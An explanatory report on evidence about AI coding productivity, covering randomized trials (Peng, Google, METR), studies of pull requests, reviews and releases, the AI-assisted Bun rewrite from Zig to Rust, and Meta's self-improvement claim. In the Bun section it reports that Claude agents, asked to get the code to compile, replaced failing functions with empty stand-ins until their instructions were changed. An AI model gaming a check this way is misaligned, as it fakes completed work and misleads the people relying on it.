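Anthropic presented the 67 percent rise in merged pull requests as rough corroboration. The figure has the advantage of being a count rather than an opinion, but it gives a spelling correction the same weight as a new payment system. In a document on its Economic Index, a project that tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic itself says that if a developer uses Claude for ten pull requests in a day and nine are minor documentation updates, counting them "misses the point". The comparison also has no control group, so anything else that changed while engineers were adopting Claude Code could account for part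 of the rise.

The count and the survey could both be too high if Claude makes small extra changes easy and engineers feel productive making them. Researchers can test this with an experiment that allows AI on some tasks and not on others. They have run several, partly because programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

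## How to read the randomized trials of AI coding tools

In a randomized trial in 2022, freelancers with an AI tool finished a small programming task in less than half the time other freelancers needed. In a second randomized trial, in 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on their own work when they could use AI. Both results can be right, because the developers, tasks and tools were different. Anyone checking an executive's claim against a trial has to ask how closely the trial's developers, tasks and tools resemble the company's.

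In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign who gets the AI tool, or which tasks people may use it on. If programmers chose for themselves, the trial would compare keen users with reluctant ones, or tasks that suit AI with tasks that don't. Random assignment evens out these differences on average, though in a small trial one side can still get faster programmers or easier tasks by luck. Researchers therefore report a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit their data.

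"50 percent faster" can mean that a programmer needs half the time, a speedup of 2, or that she produces one and a half times as much in the same time, a speedup of 1.5. Stating every result as a speedup, the old time divided by the new, avoids this confusion.

### The trials before 2025

In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*) hired 95 programmers through the freelance website Upwork. Each had to write a toy HTTP server, a program that returns web pages when a browser asks for them. The toy version only had to read a request as text and produce the right reply, without connecting to a network. The researchers randomly assigned 45 programmers to use GitHub's completion tool Copilot, while the other 50 could use anything else, including web search. The clock stopped when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Pay ranged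 from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

Thirty-five people in each group finished. They averaged 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, so the Copilot group took 56 percent less time, a speedup of 2.26 times. The confidence interval runs from 21 to 89 percent less time, or a speedup of 1.3 to about 9 times. Copilot almost certainly helped, but the size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 70 people and their times varied so much. One toy server is also weak evidence about the rest of programming. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, objected that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled a lot of the code in the model's training data.

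Zheyuan Cui and five co-authors, including Peng, tested Copilot on ordinary work at companies by comparing the number of pull requests from developers with and without access to it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm. The average gain was 26 percent, mostly among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing measurable.

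That average combines different results from different firms. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis by Cui's team, in which access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9 to 21.8 percent at Microsoft and by 7.5 to 8.7 percent at Accenture. These figures may be lower than 26 percent partly because they measure the effect of access, and some developers with access never use the tool. If half the developers with access use it and their output rises by 26 percent, the average output of everyone with access rises by only 13 percent.

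Google ran its own trial in the summer of 2024. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reported the results that October, the month in which Pichai told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code. Google gave 96 of its engineers the same job of adding a message-logging service to ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines in total. Half could use three AI features in Google's editor: completion, a tool that adapts pasted code, and one that writes code from an instruction in English. The engineers also had to update test files and build their code, so the job was much closer to paid work than the toy server.

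The AI group took 96 minutes on average, and the other group took 114. After adjusting for the engineers' seniority, how many hours a day they coded and how often they used AI tools, Paradis and her colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21 percent, a speedup of 1.27. The confidence interval runs from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more (speedups of 1.67 to 0.97), so the estimate falls just short of statistical significance. The unadjusted difference was statistically significant. Some saving is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

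This trial is unusually helpful for interpreting Google's percentages. In June 2024, completion supplied half of the characters that Google's programmers typed or accepted. In the trial that summer, a package of tools that included completion saved about a fifth of the time on one coding job. The result is also compatible with the 10 percent gain in engineering velocity that Pichai reported a year later. By the speedup formula, if such jobs took up 43 percent of the week, saving 21 percent of the time on them would speed up the whole week by 10 percent. The tools had changed by then, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

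All three studies had authors from companies that sell or build the tools. Peng worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledged the risk in evaluating their own team's product. Randomization prevents many kinds of bias but doesn't stop researchers from choosing a task that suits the tool. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes METR's 2025 trial as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers.

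### METR's trial of early 2025

METR studied how AI affects skilled developers working on code they know well. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were, on average, about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code.

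Developers listed real tasks they already wanted to do, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature, and split any that would take more than about two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor, an editor with a built-in chatbot and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI, including code completion. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked on each task, including any corrections after a colleague's review.

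METR randomized each task separately, so every developer did some work with AI allowed and some with it forbidden. If METR had randomized developers instead, it would have compared eight with eight others, and one exceptionally quick programmer could have determined the result. The tasks were also fixed before randomization, so nobody could appear more productive by using AI to split one task into three.

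The team wanted to estimate the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If tasks take 90 minutes with AI and 120 without, S is −0.25, which means they take 25 percent less time with AI. The speedup is 1 ÷ (1 + S), which is 1.33 here.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Dividing the raw averages gave 34 percent more time with AI. But the coin had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, to judge by the forecasts. The team corrected for this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

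log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is her forecast of the time without AI. The δ term adjusts for how long she expected the task to take, and ε is the remaining variation. β measures the difference AI makes between tasks with the same forecast. Using logarithms lets us convert β to a percentage change, S = e^β − 1, and keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. METR's main finding, that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with an interval of 2 to 39 percent, corresponds to a β of about 0.17. The speedup was therefore 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98.

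### What took the extra time

When the developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait, and check the results, and they were idle somewhat more. In the screen recordings that the team examined of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4 percent waiting for it.

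Becker's team considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including overconfidence in AI. The developers didn't have to use AI, so they could have avoided any slowdown by stopping when it wasn't helping. They evidently didn't notice that it wasn't, or kept hoping that the next prompt would work.

The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing away the code and doing the work by hand.

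The other three explanations concern the setting. The developers already knew how to do most of the tasks, and AI slowed them down most on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, so a change in one place could break something elsewhere. Much of what a developer needed to know wasn't written down, such as why a strange-looking line of code had to stay for compatibility with older versions. The AI had no way to learn what developers had picked up from years of work on the project.

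These explanations are less certain than the main result because splitting the 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves too few in each. The team called its evidence about the explanations speculative.

With AI allowed, developers added 47 percent more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six, so it may not be real. If it is, it matters for judging claims about the share of code AI writes, because a company that tracked only lines would have recorded a success even though the work took longer.

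### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a very small sample, but the trial's statistical power comes mostly from the 246 tasks. Several other methods of calculating the effect also showed a slowdown. However, a method that allowed for chance in which developers took part gave a somewhat wider interval, and the low end of the original interval, a 2 percent slowdown, was already close to zero. The 16 volunteers also can't represent programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that they did. They estimated that AI sped up some of the 16.

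METR's team largely agreed with critics who pointed out that the developers worked in mature code they knew well. It said the results were consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. This limits the finding, but it is still relevant to large companies, where many engineers maintain old systems they understand well. Those engineers resemble METR's developers more than they resemble freelancers writing a toy server.

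A more serious objection is that the developers lacked practice with Cursor. Nearly all had used chatbots like ChatGPT, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. METR trained them in it, and those with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the rest. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks also made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25 percent faster with AI, which many readers took as a sign that the skill takes longer to learn. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. Adding his tasks moves the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero. Two people are too few to settle the question, and METR thought it plausible that much more practice would help.

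The developers reported their own times, and these closely matched the recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the reports gave a slowdown of 24 percent and the recordings 25 percent. Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, and the developers mostly used the best models available then. Those models are now old, and the trial didn't measure how their successors affect developers' speed.

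### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers and two groups of experts whom METR paid for forecasts all expected AI to save time:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers, forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after finishing | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

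After the trial, the developers believed that a job that takes 100 minutes without AI had taken them 80 minutes with it. The trial's estimate was 119 minutes with AI.

The developers' forecasts matched the actual times fairly well in relative terms, with correlations of about 0.6, so they generally knew which jobs would be long. They were wrong specifically about the effect of AI. Nate Rush, one of the trial's two lead researchers, told IBM's Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the reason wasn't fully clear from the study. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time, and 69 percent kept using Cursor afterwards.

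METR considered this gap between perceived and measured speed better supported than the slowdown itself, and more likely to hold in other settings. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to AI, tasks took 2 percent more time, while the developers reported a 20 percent saving. METR considered a title about overestimated speedups for its main chart, but decided that this would play down the slowdown it had measured.

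People can also underestimate how much AI tools help them. The freelancers in Peng's trial guessed on average that Copilot raised their productivity by 35 percent, but they finished in 56 percent less time, which is a productivity gain of 126 percent. The two trials show that self-reports can be badly wrong in either direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from survey results won't correct them.

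Surveys have become the main source of large estimates of AI's benefits. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what AI did for them. The median respondent said it made them 3 times as fast. Median estimates of how valuable their work was with AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, depending on how the question was worded. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

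These answers are still some evidence. Tools improved a lot in the year after the trial, and respondents estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for March 2025. But only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well have been more enthusiastic than those who didn't.

### The follow-up that METR could not trust

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that the data were unreliable. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and younger projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. As before, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, but it now paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

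Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned readers about posts that had reported the first result as "an 18% productivity boost". Those posts left out the interval, the 47 new developers and METR's warning.

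METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because the work AI helps with most was the least likely to enter the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Those who joined could choose which tasks to submit, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held some back. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

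Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take her 72 hours without AI and 36 with it, a speedup of 2. If she withholds the two long tasks from the trial, it records a speedup of 1. A larger trial wouldn't fix this if developers still withheld such tasks.

The same bias can enter after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish would make work without AI look quicker than it is.

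Agents also made it hard to record how much time developers spent on each task. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while she waits. Counting the wait as time spent on the first task hides much of the benefit of working on both at once, while counting only the minutes she spends prompting and checking may leave out the time she loses switching between them. METR considered the recorded times unreliable for developers who worked this way.

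The lower pay probably increased the refusals too, so the refusals don't measure only confidence in AI. Developers may also be wrong that AI speeds them up, as they were in the first trial, and some might refuse to work without it just because they find typing tedious. METR's estimate is therefore likely a lower bound, but it could still be too high.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for signs of a larger effect in METR's data. TFD estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, but the gain on those tasks was still modest. If the tasks developers withheld from the experiment were similar to these, including them wouldn't have changed the result much. But they may have been quite different,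 because developers withheld the tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. TFD also found a 25 percent speedup for the developer who appeared to gain most. This probably overstates the benefit, because the highest of 57 noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance.

METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. That seems right. The results suggest a gain and are hard to reconcile with AI still slowing everyone down by a fifth, but they can't distinguish a 5 percent gain from a much larger one among the people and tasks not included in the study.

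### The results on one scale

The table shows the results that compare working time with AI and without it. Cui's trial is missing because it counted pull requests.

| Trial | People | Work | AI tools | Change in time (95% interval) | Speedup (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers | One toy server | Copilot | −56% (−89% to −21%) | 2.26 (1.27 to 9.1) |
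| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers | One logging service | Three editor features | −21% (−40% to +3%) | 1.27 (0.97 to 1.67) |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers | 246 of their own tasks | Mostly Cursor with Claude | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| METR, from August 2025 | 10 returning developers | Their own tasks | Newer tools, including agents | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
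| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Their own tasks | Newer tools, including agents | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The tools got better from row to row, but the speedup in the last column fell from 2.26 to 0.84 before rising again, because the work changed too. The column is therefore not a history of AI. The freelancers did a textbook exercise almost from scratch, whereas METR's developers were changing systems they had helped to build. The two METR trials come closest to a comparison over time, but only for the ten people who took part in both, and even they submitted a different selection of tasks the second time.

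### METR's pilot of November 2026

METR has since tried a design in which participants can't withhold tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing AI model to a purpose.) METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time, which excludes time an agent spends working alone.

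Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 over Opus 4.6. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it didn't measure the speedup over working alone. That speedup would be 3.6 if Opus 4.6 already makes people twice as fast at this job, and 1.8 if Opus 4.6 gives no benefit.

Comparing two models avoids the refusals that spoiled the earlier trial, because every participant gets AI. It can show whether a new model is more useful than the last one, which helps a company decide whether to upgrade. But it provides little evidence about the total effect of AI, and this trial covers only one task, which suits AI well because a computer can measure the result immediately. METR published the work as a research note, which goes through less review than its full studies.

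### Fixed tasks, chosen tasks and pull requests

Giving every participant the same task is the cleanest way to find out whether a tool helps with that task. No one can get an easier task by luck or by choice, and researchers can check all the work with the same tests. The weakness is that the researchers choose the task. Programmers were faster by a factor of 2.26 on a toy server and 1.27 on a more realistic service, but neither trial measured how much of a programmer's week is spent on similar work.

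Letting developers bring their own tasks solves that problem but introduces another, because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. METR (2026) therefore separates the tasks people would do without AI (old tasks) from those they choose once they have it (new tasks). For each set, it divides the time the work would take without AI by the time it takes with AI. A third measure compares the value of what people produce before and after they have AI.

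Suppose a programmer fixes ten bugs in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. AI cuts each fix to 3.2 hours, so the ten now take 32. She uses the eight hours she saves to build eight dashboards, each of which takes one hour with AI and would have taken ten without. Say that a dashboard is worth 0.4 of a bug fix:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 40 ÷ 32 | 1.25 |
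| Uplift on new tasks | (40 + 80) ÷ 40 | 3.0 |
| Uplift in value | (10 + 8 × 0.4) ÷ 10 | 1.32 |

Suppose a developer uses AI to do in 40 hours what would have taken her 120 hours by hand, including 80 hours on dashboards. She could truthfully report in a survey that AI makes her three times as fast. But she would never have spent 80 hours on dashboards without AI, and her output is worth only about a third more than before. This may be one reason why people in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

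METR thinks the tasks in its two trials fell somewhere between old and new. Developers already had AI when they listed their tasks, but they knew they might have to do any of them without it. The follow-up's results are therefore hard to convert into either measure, even apart from the missing tasks.

Pull requests have different strengths as a measure. A company records them automatically for thousands of people over months of ordinary work, so the data don't depend on developers remembering how long tasks took. With so many developers, researchers can detect effects that a trial of 16 people would miss. They can also randomize access to AI by person, so a developer who takes on different work because of AI is still counted.

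But a pull request has no fixed size. Becker and colleagues object that AI could lead developers to divide the same work into smaller pieces. If a developer used to submit ten pull requests of 300 lines and now submits 12.6 of about 238, her count has risen 26 percent, but she has still written about 3,000 lines. Randomization can establish that AI caused the extra pull requests, but not that they contain extra work. Counting pull requests can also understate AI's effect, since a developer with an agent might put a change to 40 files into one large pull request and so appear less productive.

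The 26 percent average is still good evidence that Copilot changed what Cui's developers did, and it doesn't show that they split up their work. Researchers could test that objection by checking whether pull requests shrank, how many later needed fixing, and whether the company finished more of its planned projects. Fewer studies follow the work that far. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes one in which developers with AI wrote much more code but didn't release as much new software.

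## How to check whether more code became more software

Code is useful only once somebody runs it. Before it reaches users, it goes into a commit, a pull request, the shared code base and usually a release, which is a numbered version that people can install. To find out whether AI produced more software, you can count the same programmers' output at each stage and see where the growth drops off. No single study covers every stage. One team followed a company's code until it was merged into the shared code base, and another followed public code to releases and, more loosely, to users.

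### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on records the company provided for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026.

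Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate AI's contribution, He's team compared the change in each developer's output after she started using an AI tool with colleagues' output in the same months. They estimated that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, multiplied output by about 1.46. The rest of the increase came from a company-wide trend that the method can't assign to any cause. The size of AI's effect is less certain than its direction, since the estimated gains, averaged over all the months after each developer started, ranged from 14 to 42 percent depending on the statistical method.

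The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers apparently didn't meet the official target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the increase may only mean that AI writes longer code, and He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the extra code was worth.

They call their results an upper bound rather than an industry average, because almost everything at this company favoured AI. It didn't limit spending on AI tools, and much of its code was new. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 percent. In older repositories, the estimated increase was 12 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A bank with 30-year-old systems should expect something closer to the second figure. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per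 developer, while pull requests per developer rose to 1.7 times their earlier level, so the company was spending about 12 times as much on Claude Code per pull request.

### Review, reverts and bug fixes

The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, because it also had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Applying the shares that He and colleagues reported to every 100 pull requests at the start gives roughly this:

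| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19 | 260 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more than before, but nine times as many pull requests got no human review. Many of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

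The company still merged most of the extra code. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91 percent to 85, which He's team describes as essentially flat. At those rates, each active developer went from about 19.3 merged pull requests a month to 37.7, or 1.95 times as many. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the company has changed who reviews the code.

Reverts and bug fixes after the merge are more informative. The share of pull requests that revert an earlier one fell slightly, when it should have risen if reviewers had let through a lot of bad code. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

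By April 2026, developers were opening 2.1 times as many pull requests for features as before, but 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones that AI had introduced. Either is plausible, since AI also makes it easier to work through a backlog of small bugs that nobody had time for.

This evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a slow decline. These measures would not detect a fault that appears after six months, a service outage, or code that none of the engineers understands. He's team also did not measure releases or what customers did with the product.

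### From commits to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied later stages of software development. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. They went back a year because a developer who seems not to use AI today may be using it privately.

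People often adopt a new tool when they are about to get busy, which would make any tool appear to increase output. Demirer and colleagues therefore ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI tool, and found a lasting 23 percent rise in commits. Even if that entire rise reflects busy periods rather than Docker's usefulness, it is far below the 109 percent rise they found for agents.

The table shows growth 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the initial burst of experimenting had passed. Supervised agents work alongside the developer. The third column adds autonomous agents, which work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

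| Stage | Completion (2022) | Supervised agents (2025) | All tools added up | Share of the growth in commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,628% | |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% | |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 179% | 100% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 148% | 83% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 53% | 30% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% | 17% |

About a sixth of the growth in commits reached releases (30 ÷ 179). For lines of code, which are closer to what executives count, the share was about 2 percent. The figure for pull requests stays relatively high in the third column mainly because autonomous agents open them without a developer's help.

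The headline figure of 180 percent more commits is the sum of three separate estimates (36, 109 and 34 percent). The first comes from people who adopted code completion in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the figure is a rough total, not the measured increase for an average developer.

If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, the average release contains more than twice as many commits and may well do more for its users. Many teams also release on a schedule. A team that ships every Monday makes 52 releases a year whether or not it uses AI. The smaller rise in releases therefore doesn't show that five-sixths of the extra commits were wasted.

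The release figures also cover fewer people, because Demirer's team could calculate a percentage only for developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. Among the 2022 Copilot adopters, 3,522 of about 14,000 had done so. These are probably busier developers, and AI raised busier developers' commits by a smaller percentage. Supervised agents raised commits by 62 percent among the most active quarter of developers and 217 percent among the least active. If the developers who had published releases gained only 62 percent in commits, their releases grew about a third as much as their commits, rather than a fifth as much. However, Demirer and colleagues report that growth shrinks along the chain at all levels of activity, so the difference between the groups can't explain all of the shrinkage.

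### Why the growth shrinks

They attribute this to weak links in software production. Each stage needs human work as well as the output of the stage before, so when AI speeds up one stage, the people at the next one limit the output. How much of the speedup reaches finished software depends on how well plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, code can't replace any human effort, and the higher σ is, the more it can replace. Demirer's team estimated σ at 0.25.

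In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A while people put in the same effort at the next, the next stage grows by:

gain = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when it receives 1 percent more from the stage before. If σ is 0.25, which makes ρ −3, and θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Multiplying the code by ten raises that output by 26 percent, about the same as an infinite supply would.

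The model holds people's effort fixed at the later stages, which is too pessimistic if programmers spend the hours AI saves them on reviewing and releasing. The 0.25 comes from fitting the model to the shrinkage, so it measures how tight the bottleneck would have to be and isn't separate proof that there is one. Agents write wordier code than people, which could partly explain why commits grew less than lines of code, even without a bottleneck. But it can't explain why releases grew so much less than pull requests.

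### From releases to users

For the last stage, Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge up to May 2026. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store, rose mildly on Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four. The share of new apps that failed to find even a modest audience rose.

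The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate these explanations. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the new ones were good. This part of the study tracks trends across whole stores without a matched comparison group, and it leaves out the software that companies write for themselves, so it is better evidence about hobbyists and small developers than about engineers at Google or Anthropic.

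### Half a million lines in eleven days

The best counterevidence comes from a single project, Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Sumner (2026), describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he and about 64 copies of Claude translated it from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, between 3 and 14 May 2026. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it.

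By his estimate, that is three years of work in eleven days, roughly a hundredfold gain. The comparison is a guess, and it leaves out the work after the merge, including eleven rounds of security review. Doing the job by hand may also take more than a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such rewrites usually overrun, because colleagues keep adding features to the old version that then need translating too. But Sumner says his team would never have attempted the rewrite by hand, so the hundredfold figure overstates what the company gained, for the same reason that speed on AI-enabled "new tasks" overstates the gain from those.

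Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a version of Claude the company had not yet released. Outsiders can check some of his account. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Sumner says it has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison found Bun 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code when the newest release on GitHub was 1.3.14, so the translated code did reach users. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

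That was the aim, and it also makes the job unusually suitable for AI. The old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do, so an agent could check how a function should behave by reading the original. A new product has no original to consult, so somebody has to decide what customers need, how the parts should fit together and which features to leave out.

Bun also had more than 60,000 tests, written in a third language, so they worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. They made over a million checks and could show the agents what was still broken without a person's help. A colleague ordinarily has to do much of that checking, which Demirer's account identifies as the weak link. Here, tests that people had developed over years replaced much of that work. The job also split into 1,448 files, which the agents could translate in parallel. For each change, one copy of Claude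 wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections.

Even so, the translation needed an expert in charge. Sumner spent about three hours working out the translation rules with Claude before it wrote any code, and then watched the agents for most of the eleven days. At one point, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, and he had to change their instructions. The translation also introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, mostly in places where the Zig and Rust code looked the same but behaved differently. The team has since fixed them.

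Bun also shows that the counts at each stage are a poor guide to a single project. Claude's 6,502 commits, excluding merges, became one merged pull request. When Sumner published his account eight weeks later, the Rust version was still a preview and had no numbered releases. This successful project would therefore have looked like a total failure if measured by releases per commit. It added a million lines, which would have looked like an enormous advance in a count of AI-written code, although the project was meant to leave what Bun does for its users almost unchanged.

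### What was true when the executives spoke

The Google figures that Pichai gave in October 2024 and April 2025 mainly measured accepted suggestions. The closest evidence in Demirer's data is for code completion, which was associated with 36 percent more commits and 10 percent more releases. Those developers used the 2022 version of Copilot, so the 2024 tools probably did somewhat better, but the data don't suggest that completion greatly increased how much software people shipped.

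Agents had larger effects, and most of the growth came late. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch in February 2025. Their gain in commits stabilized over the summer, then rose steeply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, that November. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose only about 12 percent when they first adopted AI, but reached double its old level after about nine months.

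The two teams disagree about the cause of the growth. He and colleagues link most of it to accumulated use of AI, though they can't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer's team credits the models, partly because the 2022 Copilot users, whose model didn't change, showed no such late rise. Under either explanation, the gains of spring 2026 weren't available to executives making claims a year earlier, so the 2026 figures can't prove an early 2025 claim that AI had doubled engineers' output. Nor does the 10 percent figure from 2022 show that today's agents achieve little.

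## How to test a claim that AI is improving itself

Mark Zuckerberg opened a letter that Meta published on 30 July 2025 by saying that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and then said that superintelligence was in sight. He didn't say which systems had improved, what they had changed or how much better they had become, so anyone checking the claim has to find those details elsewhere.

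### What improved at Meta

Zuckerberg repeated the claim to investors the same day, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), adding only a definition of superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way. He gave an example later in the call, when an analyst asked what he had learned about AI in recent months. He said that teams at Meta had adapted the Llama 4 model to build agents that "can help improve the Facebook algorithm". He thought this was fairly profound, but said it was happening "in low volume" and he wasn't sure it had contributed much to the quarter's earnings.

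Zuckerberg confirmed the example in a later interview, excerpted in Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He said a Facebook team had turned a version of Llama 4 into an autonomous agent, which had checked in a number of changes to parts of the algorithm. He compared the changes to work that would get a mid-level engineer promoted. He said he had written "glimpses" because they were still a low percentage of all the improvements Meta was making to Facebook and Instagram.

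So Facebook's algorithm improved, not Llama 4. That algorithm is an AI system, so one of Meta's AI systems did improve another, and Zuckerberg could fairly describe this as AI building AI. But "improving themselves" suggests that the agent got better at making improvements, and nothing in his example shows that. For that to happen, the better algorithm would have had to help Meta build a better Llama. The only obvious way it could do so is by keeping people on Facebook longer, which would bring in more advertising revenue for Meta to spend on chips. But any profitable product can help an AI company buy chips, so if this counted as self-improvement, every such product would be part of a self-improving AI.

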